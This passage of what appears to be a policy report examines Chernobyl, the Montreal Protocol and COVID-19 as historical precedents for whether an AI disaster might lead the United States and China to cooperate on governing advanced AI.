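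Chernobyl spread the same fear around the world. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on the American institute. Its teams of engineers visit one another's plants and report their findings in confidence. This let engineers inspect reactors in the rival bloc that the host governments might never have opened to foreign officials. Cooperation was easier because Soviet and American power stations could not compete for customers.

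Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies, describing them too as hostages of one another. A disaster at one AI company could ruin the others' reputations. But AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and engineers inspecting a rival would learn things that could help their own employer. Such inspections would need much more trust than they do in the nuclear industry, or inspectors who worked for none of the companies.

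Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on a general duty to run reactors safely. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western Europeans were worried about ageing Soviet-built reactors in countries with little money to fix them. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) contains general principles and no detailed standards, and its preamble describes it as an "incentive Convention". It applies only to civil power plants on land, which excludes research reactors, submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for bombs.

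Each member must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and must review the safety of its existing plants. If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it should close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when setting the date. Members report on their own performance and meet at least every three years to question one another in confidential debates. They do not review individual plants at these meetings, and they rely on what each government tells them.

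This peer review may have done some good. *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that most member countries thought the convention had strengthened safety. This is fairly weak evidence, because they were judging a system they ran themselves. It also took about two decades for all of them to make their national reports public, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

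Ukraine and Lithuania shut down their Chernobyl-type reactors after other governments gave them incentives to do so. Chernobyl's three surviving reactors were running again by the end of 1987, and the last stopped only in December 2000, after years of bargaining in which Western governments promised Ukraine money. Lithuania closed its two reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership.

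### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Like Chernobyl, the accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Although the IAEA had 25 more years of experience by then, its members responded with a non-binding action plan.

Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required companies to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Existing plants would also have had to work towards this goal, which could have meant expensive rebuilding or early closure. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and the members abandoned it in February 2015. Daily Energy Insider's *Nuclear officials convene to exchange peer review safety work* reports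 that they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The Declaration has much the same goals as the Swiss proposal but no legal force, and it asks for improvements to existing plants only where these are reasonably practicable.

American and Russian diplomats took the same side less than a year after Russia's annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations between their governments. The two rivals could still cooperate, but their shared interest was in avoiding the cost of stricter rules.

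The outcome differed from 1986 because most of the fallout landed in the Pacific or in Japan, so few governments faced voters who wanted protection from a careless neighbour. The Swiss proposal would also have cost far more than a promise to report accidents.

Some governments acted alone or with close partners. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in 2023. The European Union wrote goals similar to Switzerland's into binding law for its members. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed and has since built more reactors than any other country.

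### A Soviet accident or a nuclear one

Fukushima might have surprised governments less if they had not insisted in 1986 that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen to them. The G7 leaders declared in Tokyo that "each of our countries meets exacting standards" and criticised the Soviet Union for failing to inform others, though they still knew very little about the cause of the accident. *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (The Japan Times, 2017) describes diplomatic records showing that Japan, the host, had references to "radiation" and "concerns" removed from a draft of the statement. The Japanese government wanted to protect its own plans for nuclear power.

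American officials had the same worry. In Time's *Deadly Meltdown*, a White House spokesman called American plants "quite different from the Soviet system", and another aide said the administration did not want the "hysteria" to spread to the American power industry. In a weekly radio address quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Ronald Reagan ripped the Soviet cover-up of Chernobyl*, Reagan contrasted the openness of free nations with Soviet "secrecy and stubborn refusal" to inform the world.

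They were partly right. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type in which the nuclear reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam. In a typical American reactor, losing the water slows the reaction down. The RBMK also lacked the strong containment building that had kept most of the radiation inside at Three Mile Island. Because of Soviet secrecy, the operators had never learned that pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly increase the reactor's power. Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMKs after the accident. But people who blamed only the RBMK had little reason to ask what could go wrong with their own reactors, including American designs like the ones that later failed at Fukushima.

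The United States did closely examine one of its reactors, the N Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Like the RBMK, it contained graphite and had no full containment building. The government shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it, so an accident in a rival country helped to close part of a weapons programme. The United States could give up the reactor easily because it already had plenty of plutonium.

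In his *Address on Soviet Television (Chernobyl)* (1986), Gorbachev accused Western politicians of an "unbridled anti-Soviet campaign" and pointed out that American authorities had taken ten days to inform Congress about Three Mile Island. The White House replied the same day that his charges were unfounded.

Both sides were more sensible in private. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco" and thought the United States could "capitalize on this indirectly". But he advised against exploiting it too openly, because that might back Gorbachev into a corner in the arms talks. On 3 July Gorbachev told the Politburo that the staff had caused the accident but that the reactor's physics explained its scale. According to notes of that meeting published by the National Security Archive (1986), he complained that scientists and ministers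 had insisted for 30 years that everything was reliable.

Mutual blame did not prevent the conventions, because the main Western complaint was about secrecy, which a duty to report accidents addressed. Blame would be a bigger obstacle to an agreement to stop building something, because each side could argue that only the other was careless and needed to stop.

### Whether Chernobyl helped to end the arms race

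Some writers think Chernobyl had a much larger effect than its treaties. An article in The Washington Post argues that the accident made Gorbachev distrust the secretive Soviet military-industrial complex and strengthened his commitment to arms control. It says this commitment led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range weapons. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* reports that the combined American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and fell to about 8,000 by 2018. If the accident caused even part of this decline, it would be the best precedent for hoping that an AI disaster could slow a race between great powers.

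Gorbachev linked Chernobyl to the danger of nuclear war both in public and in private. He said on television that the accident had shown "what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind", in the translation given by The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (1986), he told colleagues that one or two accidents like this would hurt the country more than a total nuclear war.

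The accident probably did affect nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had stopped its tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing. On 24 March 1986, a month before the explosion, Gorbachev told a small group of officials that the Americans were forcing him to end the moratorium. The Gorbachev Foundation's record, *Small Meeting on Leaving the Moratorium* (1986), also shows that he was pleased with the "big political gain" it had brought. In April the Soviet government announced that the moratorium no longer bound it. After Chernobyl, on 14 May, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 6 August, the anniversary of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported that he extended it again in August.

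Gorbachev was probably both frightened and keen to repair his country's image. One Western diplomat in Moscow called the extension of the test moratorium "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage" of the accident. But every month without tests put the Soviet military at a disadvantage, and the Americans could check that the Soviets were complying. In July the Soviet government even let scientists from an American environmental group set up seismographs near its main test site, though Khrushchev had called such visitors spies.

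Washington still did not join the moratorium. In its reply of 14 May (Reagan Library, 1986), the White House questioned the point of a summit confined to nuclear testing and said that the Soviet Union had not responded to its offer of talks between experts. American officials wanted to keep testing to maintain and improve their weapons, and Chernobyl had not changed that. The moratorium soon caused concern in Moscow too. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign media, quoted a senior Soviet official calling it a "risky step" while the United States went on testing. The Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

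Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a far bigger agreement when they met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles, and the two then discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted the United States to give up testing its planned missile defences in space, and Reagan refused. The National Security Archive concludes that such a deal needed more trust than either side had yet developed.

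Gorbachev later dropped his demand that every issue be settled together, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty. It eliminated about 2,700 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors from each country check the other's bases. In 1981, Reagan had proposed abolishing most of these missiles.

Gorbachev also wanted to disarm before the accident. On 15 January 1986, more than three months before the explosion, he publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Gorbachev (2006) cites this proposal when he rejects the suggestion that the cost of Chernobyl forced him to stop the arms race, though he adds that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else". In his television address, he said the disaster had strengthened his belief in the foreign policy the Communist Party had adopted that February.

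The historian Vladislav Zubok treats the accident as a turning point in Soviet disarmament, but thinks Gorbachev's programme of reform, and the idealism that went with it, mattered far more. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* argues that Gorbachev at first saw disarmament mostly as a way to improve relations with the West, which would help him reform the Soviet economy. After Chernobyl, Gorbachev came to see it as a moral duty and part of remaking the international order. Zubok links this change to the Stockholm talks of September 1986, at which the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time. This is perhaps the best evidence that the accident made Soviet leaders less secretive about military matters.

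Economic pressure mattered too. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that they would lose a new arms race because it was "beyond our capabilities". Zubok's *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* describes the accident as wrecking the leadership's long-term economic plans, so the accident's cost may have mattered more than Gorbachev admitted.

Gorbachev also had unusual power to act on his beliefs. According to Zubok, he used Chernobyl to attack the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. When a German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside the Kremlin in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister and remove many senior officers. These incidents helped him overcome opponents of a policy he had already chosen. A leader who wanted more weapons might have told the Politburo that Chernobyl had made the country look weak.

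The American government could sign arms treaties with the Soviet Union without reconsidering its aims. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations used the talks on long-range weapons to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

Britain and France are a rough comparison, because fallout from Chernobyl reached both countries and neither had a leader who already wanted to disarm. British officials restricted sheep sales in parts of Wales until 2012 because of the fallout. In September 1986, the month of the Vienna conventions, Britain began building its first submarine for Trident nuclear missiles. France's arsenal kept growing until the early 1990s.

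## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone high above Antarctica was falling every spring to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages eyes. Twenty-eight months later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the chemicals responsible, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making most of them. The Montreal Protocol went further than the Chernobyl conventions, which covered only warnings and help after an accident, because it phased out the dangerous activity itself.

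People who want a treaty on AI therefore like to cite the Montreal Protocol. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a moratorium on the largest AI training runs and a single international body for advanced AI, gives the simplest version of the story, in which scientists found that man-made chemicals were making a hole in the ozone layer and the international community agreed to phase them out. The actual order of events was more complicated, and it matters for judging how much effect the hole had.

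### Eleven years of argument before the hole

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they were nonflammable, nontoxic and stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that, because CFCs were so stable, they would drift up to the stratosphere. There, sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in a chain reaction.

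Nobody had yet measured any such loss, but Americans took the idea seriously. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), which compares the ozone and climate treaties, reports that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Most Western European governments refused, partly because their chemical companies opposed a ban. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, recalled in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that he had come across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

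The spray-can bans helped only for a while. Other uses of CFCs grew, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the bans, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a reader's notes on a 1993 study by the historian Edward Parson. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans too, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

In March 1985 diplomats in Vienna adopted a convention that committed countries to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. They also authorized the UN Environment Programme to start negotiations on a protocol that would set limits. The paper announcing the ozone hole appeared two months after the convention, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Governments had therefore provided for negotiations on a binding treaty before the public knew about the hole.

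The hole surprised almost everyone. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect, but once it passed about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed each spring. The British team that found the hole hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

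Serious negotiations began in December 1986. The United States wanted cuts of 95 per cent and the European Community wanted a freeze. On 16 September 1987 they settled on a 50 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were then flying instruments through the hole to find its cause. Their first results, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss so far.

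In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the ozone hole. It also found that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Ninety-three nations met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end production of most ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000. EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* describes a 1992 meeting in Copenhagen that brought the CFC deadline forward to January 1996.

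### How much the hole contributed

Many accounts give the ozone hole much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the treaty as "spurred on" by the discovery. Jehn (2026), drawing on a retrospective study by Albrecht and Parker, calls the discovery a dramatic event that created urgency after decades of groundwork. According to Jehn, the public cared because people could easily imagine a hole in a shield around the Earth, similar to the energy shields in *Star Trek*, and could act on the news by staying out of the sun.

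Benedick, who attended the talks, calls the treaty preventive action and denies that it was a response to harmful events. He recalls that most scientists then considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Delegates bargained over projections from models that did not include it. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most of the negotiating countries lay, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions.

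Parson also gives the main credit to scientific assessments rather than the hole. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) summarises his view that the assessments broke the deadlock because policymakers accepted them as authoritative. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on a joint assessment, published in 1986, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who carried such findings into governments and companies, and had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer.

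The dates support Benedick's account that diplomats acted with foresight, though he has some reason to prefer it. When the treaty was signed, no authoritative body had yet blamed CFCs for the hole. Sunstein includes the Ozone Trends Panel's report among the findings that helped lead to the Montreal Protocol, but it came out six months after the signing.

Still, delegates could set the hole aside more easily than voters and senators could. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, an early cut of at least half and eventually their near-elimination. DuPont had backed an international freeze in 1986, a year after the hole was discovered. The hole probably contributed to both decisions, but the major scientific assessment appeared at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much.

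Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, adds causes that had little to do with science. Officials in several American agencies pushed for a strong treaty against resistance from the White House. American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face the same rules, and the European Community softened its position after the German Green party entered parliament. The British government opposed controls until after Montreal and, in his account, was outmanoeuvred.

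The hole had a much clearer effect after the treaty, once scientists knew its cause. In March 1988, DuPont responded to the Trends Panel by announcing that it would stop making CFCs. By 1990 the European Community wanted a complete phase-out. Benedick says that CFCs disappeared faster than any of the negotiators in Montreal could have imagined. The treaty made this possible because its members had agreed to meet regularly and adjust the limits as the science changed. Without it, governments alarmed in 1988 would have had to start negotiating from the beginning.

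### Why cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States

Before the final negotiations, American officials argued over whether strong controls were worth their cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced the following estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Every country follows the protocol | Only the United States follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
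| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Such long-range estimates are uncertain and depend on giving considerable weight to people not yet born. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of the United States acting alone by a factor of 60, the benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

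In both of the games described earlier, a state that holds back alone gets its worst outcome, but here the United States expected to gain $1.35 trillion by doing so. Fear of the consequences was enough reason to hold back, as in the Safe Harmony that Roussel and colleagues describe. The United States still wanted a treaty, because its own cuts would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected a 50 per cent loss of ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent with American cuts alone, and 1.2 per cent with a global agreement.

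Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Leading estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than it would gain, and American politicians of both parties rejected it. He concludes that perceived national costs and benefits explain most of the difference. Grundmann replies that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive part in the ozone decision, and that a coalition of officials prevailed despite Reagan's long resistance. But Sunstein quotes Benedick describing a study by the president's economic advisers as "a major break" in the fight within the administration. The officials who wanted a treaty pressed the issue, and the study then made it easier for them to win.

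The cost was low partly because industry found substitutes, but historians dispute the timing. In a reply published by Grist (2011), Parson rejects the popular story that DuPont had secretly developed a replacement and wanted the treaty to beat its European rivals. In 1979 DuPont had reported that alternatives were possible but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. The company stopped looking when the threat of regulation faded, and in 1986 it could only repeat its 1979 findings.

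American producers did accept a freeze that year, but Parson says they "screamed bloody murder" over the 50 per cent cut. The important technical breakthroughs began in early 1988, after governments had committed themselves. Parson traces the story of the secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, the British producer. Sunstein appears to rely on the same paper for his claim that the hole "dramatically transformed" the politics of the negotiations, which is another reason to treat the claim with some caution.

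Commercial interest could still have mattered under Parson's chronology. Once an American company expected limits at home, it had good reason to want them everywhere, so that foreign competitors could not keep selling cheap CFCs and its substitutes would have a world market. Falkner (2005) regards this kind of business support as a key factor in the treaty's success. Parson's chronology also suggests that governments can agree to restrict a product before a cheap alternative is available, though in 1987 they at least knew which chemicals might work as substitutes.

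### How the treaty made joining worthwhile for others

Many countries had less to gain than the United States. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Wealthy countries had caused most of the damage, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. A small country could reason that its own CFCs hardly mattered and that it would benefit from everyone else's cuts anyway. For such a country, the problem looked much more like a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Epstein and colleagues describe it.

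The treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Jehn, drawing on the work of the economist Scott Barrett, explains that a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, and lost more of them as more countries joined.

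To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a small country 10. Without trade restrictions, it does better to stay out however many others join. Now suppose that it has ten trading partners, and that if it stays out, trade restrictions cost it 2 for each partner that has joined. If four have joined, staying out costs it 8, so it stays out. If six have joined, staying out costs it 12, so it joins. The restrictions turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country will join if it expects enough others to.

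Payments can lower the number of partners a country needs before it joins. If the other members paid the country 6 towards its costs, it would join once three partners had joined. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to cut it, and in 1990 the London meeting added a Multilateral Fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Soviet Union, which had opposed controls, got permission at Montreal to count CFC factories it was already building in its baseline.

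According to the notes in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson's 1993 study found that trade sanctions were the deciding factor for some countries that joined the treaty, and that Taiwan and South Korea complied energetically even while outside it. The United States could also threaten its own sanctions. In 1987 members of Congress introduced bills to cut American use of CFCs and restrict trade with countries that did not do the same, and Benedick told a congressional hearing that the bills helped him negotiate.

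Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by almost 100 per cent. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised by the American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### What AI lacks

The treaty worked less well when its limits were expensive for a powerful group. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers use to sterilise soil, also destroys ozone. Jehn recounts how American farmers, including strawberry growers, lobbied to keep it, and how governments widened the treaty's exemptions to cover cases where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed the phase-out by years, although research suggested that farmers could replace the gas fairly easily. The delay happened even though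 the United States had led the campaign against CFCs and the ozone hole was by then famous.

Advanced AI has far more powerful defenders than methyl bromide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus on the risk, alternative technologies and payments that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. It notes that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. CFCs were worth billions of dollars to their makers, but no government thought having the most refrigerants would let a country dominate the others. Giving them up cost a state some money but did not make it less secure.

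It would also be harder to find a substitute for the most powerful AI than it was for CFCs. *MAGIC* argues that its moratorium would leave most current AI development alone, so ordinary AI could perhaps serve as the substitute, as new refrigerants did for CFCs. This might satisfy hospitals and software companies, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the most powerful system because nobody else has one. The proposal also sets aside the question of whether its plan is politically feasible.

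Cheating on CFCs was also fairly easy to detect, because anyone can sample the air the gases end up in. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which no country was supposed to be making anymore, had been rising since about 2012. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2020 emissions had fallen again.

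The problem was discovered without inspecting a Chinese factory, but discovering it took about six years. That delay did limited harm to the ozone layer, which recovers over decades. In an AI race, a delay that long could be decisive, as the example based on the RAND model showed.

Detecting a secret AI programme may also require much more access. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, suggests that inspectors might have to visit sites and examine code and data centres. It notes that worries about proprietary information contributed to the rejection of a verification system for the ban on biological weapons. American and Chinese AI companies would have at least as much proprietary information to protect.

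Trade restrictions might be easier to copy, since very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. But the United States already restricts sales of these chips to China to stay ahead. To use chips the way the Montreal Protocol used CFCs, it would have to offer China a reliable supply in return for restraint, and so give up part of its lead.

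## COVID-19 and the rivalry between the United States and China

COVID-19 is the strongest counterexample to the hope that a disaster would bring Washington and Beijing together. The disease has killed more than 7 million people worldwide, including 1.2 million in the United States, according to the American Public Health Association. Several outside estimates put deaths in China at more than a million after the government lifted restrictions in December 2022. China had the first patients and samples, and American companies were among the best vaccine developers, so each country had something the other needed. Yet relations were much worse at the end of 2020 than at the beginning.

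### From praise to blame

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about patients with an illness like SARS, a dangerous lung disease that had spread from China in 2003. Police made him sign a statement saying he had spread falsehoods. City officials announced the outbreak on 31 December, but the Chinese government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

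Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but the government told them not to publish it. On 11 January the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen released it anyway through an Australian colleague. The next day, the authorities shut his laboratory for "rectification" and China officially shared the genome. Within two more days, the American company Moderna had used the sequence to finalize its vaccine design.

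Donald Trump had just signed a trade deal with China and was friendly at first. On 24 January he thanked Xi Jinping on Twitter for China's "efforts and transparency". A week later he barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from entering the United States, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of spreading panic. In late March China closed its own borders to nearly all foreigners.

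The United States and China began to quarrel over who was to blame for the pandemic in March 2020, as the virus spread through American cities. On 12 March, Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US Army might have brought the disease to Wuhan, where soldiers from many countries had competed in a sports event the previous October. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". When the G7 foreign ministers met on 25 March, they could not agree on a joint statement because the Americans insisted on the name "Wuhan virus". By contrast, G7 leaders had jointly called for a treaty nine days after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

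Trump then turned against the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. He froze American funding in April and announced in late May that he was ending the relationship. Quick News Africa's *US severs ties with WHO* reports that he accused the agency of failing to hold Beijing to account. His government gave formal notice of withdrawal in July, but Joe Biden cancelled it on his first day as president in January 2021.

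### An origin that nobody could establish

Scientists have two main explanations for how the pandemic began. The virus may have passed from animals to people, perhaps at a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, or it may have escaped from a Wuhan laboratory where researchers studied bat coronaviruses. Many virologists favour the market explanation because many of the earliest known patients lived near the market or had links to it, but the evidence is incomplete.

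In 2021 a joint team from the WHO and China judged it "extremely unlikely" that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic. The WHO's director-general said the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough, and China rejected a second study that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. In 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had not shared. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, mostly with low confidence.

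Politicians have been less cautious. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. Less than two weeks later the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the disease might have appeared in the United States first. In January 2026 the US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) still described a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China" and accused Beijing of withholding early genetic sequences and information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

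The Option Space contrasts the uncertainty about the virus's origin with the traceable fallout from Chernobyl, and considers this ambiguity a notable barrier to quick technical cooperation. Scientists could tell from the genome what the virus was related to, but not how the first person caught it. Chinese officials, who might have been embarrassed by the answer, controlled most of the evidence. When they refused a request, Americans could take it as a sign of guilt, and the officials could see the request itself as an attempt to convict them. Soon after Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, and later on Australian wine.

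An AI accident could leave investigators in a similar position. The company that built the system would hold the best evidence, such as records of the system's training and behavior, and the company's government might have military reasons to keep those records secret.

### Why blaming the other side paid

The pandemic reached the United States in an election year. In April 2020 a Republican strategy memo advised Senate candidates, "Don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban — attack China." A Biden campaign advertisement claimed that Trump had "rolled over for the Chinese". So neither party's candidate had much to gain by telling voters that the United States needed Beijing's help.

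Chinese leaders also needed someone else to blame. Li Wenliang's death from COVID-19 in February set off a rare wave of public anger at censorship. By the summer, China had few cases and the United States had many, so Chinese state media could present the pandemic as proof that the Chinese system worked better. A University of California San Diego survey found that Chinese city-dwellers' average rating of the United States fell from about 5.8 to 4.8 out of 10 between June 2019 and May 2020, while their trust in their own central government rose.

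The two countries thus suffered at different times, so each government could look at the other's worst months and conclude that its rival was incompetent. That conclusion would be harder to reach if a blackout struck both countries on the same day.

### Masks and vaccines

Both governments also had reason to hoard. China bought about 2 billion masks abroad in the five weeks after it locked down Wuhan. In April the White House asked the American manufacturer 3M to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America, but relented within days.

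In 2020 the WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries according to population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. The Trump administration refused to join, saying it would not be constrained by organisations influenced by "the corrupt World Health Organization and China". China did join, but it sold or donated most of its exported doses directly to other governments, which earned it more gratitude. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, stopped most exports in spring 2021 when its own epidemic surged.

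The Option Space attributes COVAX's failings to poor coordination, supply problems and wealthy countries that bought far more than their share. It notes that everyone understood the problem, but governments had political incentives to put their own voters first. A government that gave away scarce doses in early 2021 would have left some of its own people to die, so it would not have shared equally even if it had trusted its rivals completely.

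The rivalry extended beyond supplies to vaccines and treatments. In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with crimes that included looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. The US military secretly ran a social media campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines in developing countries, as a senior defence official later acknowledged. Beijing never offered Western mRNA vaccines to the general public on the mainland, although they protected people better than two doses of the Chinese ones.

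Genetic sequences were easier to share because others could use them without taking anything away from the scientists who shared them, as Moderna did with Zhang's. American and Chinese researchers kept writing papers together while their governments traded insults. Methods for making AI safer can be copied in the same way, but the chips that run the most advanced AI cannot. If an accident convinced governments that only stronger AI could protect them from rogue systems, they would probably treat those chips as they treated vaccines.

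### How much the pandemic added

The pandemic worsened relations that were already bad. The United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted American sales to the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019. The polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked Americans about China since 2005. The table combines percentages from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) and *Topline questionnaire* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

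| Survey | Unfavourable view of China (by phone) | Unfavourable view of China (online) | No confidence in Xi (by phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | – | 60 |
| 2018 | 48 | – | 50 |
| 2019 | 60 | – | 49 |
| Spring 2020 | 66 | 79 | 71 |
| Summer 2020 | 73 | – | 77 |
| 2021 | – | 77 | – |
| 2022 | – | 82 | – |
| 2023 | – | 83 | – |
| 2024 | – | 81 | – |
| 2025 | – | 77 | – |
| 2026 | – | 71 | – |

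The rise in Americans' unfavourable views of China, from 48 per cent in 2018 to 83 per cent in 2023, cannot all be attributed to the pandemic. Pew moved from telephone to online surveys in between, and in spring 2020 the online survey gave a figure 13 points higher. In the telephone series, unfavourable views rose by 12 points in the year before the pandemic and by 13 points from spring 2019 to summer 2020. The online series rose only 4 points from March 2020 to its peak. Unfavourable views had also been growing before the trade war, from 29 per cent in 2006 to 55 per cent in 2016.

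By contrast, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs did not grow during the first year of the trade war. It then rose from 49 to 71 per cent in a single year, and to 77 per cent by the summer. Other events contributed, including the protests in Hong Kong and reports about the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but the timing suggests that the pandemic did real damage. Cooperation in the assurance game depends on something close to trust in the rival's leader, so this loss of confidence is a worse sign for cooperation than a general dislike of China.

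The hostility has since eased. By 2026, 27 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of China, nearly double the low point in 2023, and 28 per cent called the country an enemy, down from 42 per cent in 2024. Yeung (2026), in *As Trump attacks friends and foes, Americans are changing their minds*, discusses the change in the context of Trump's trade wars with friendly countries.

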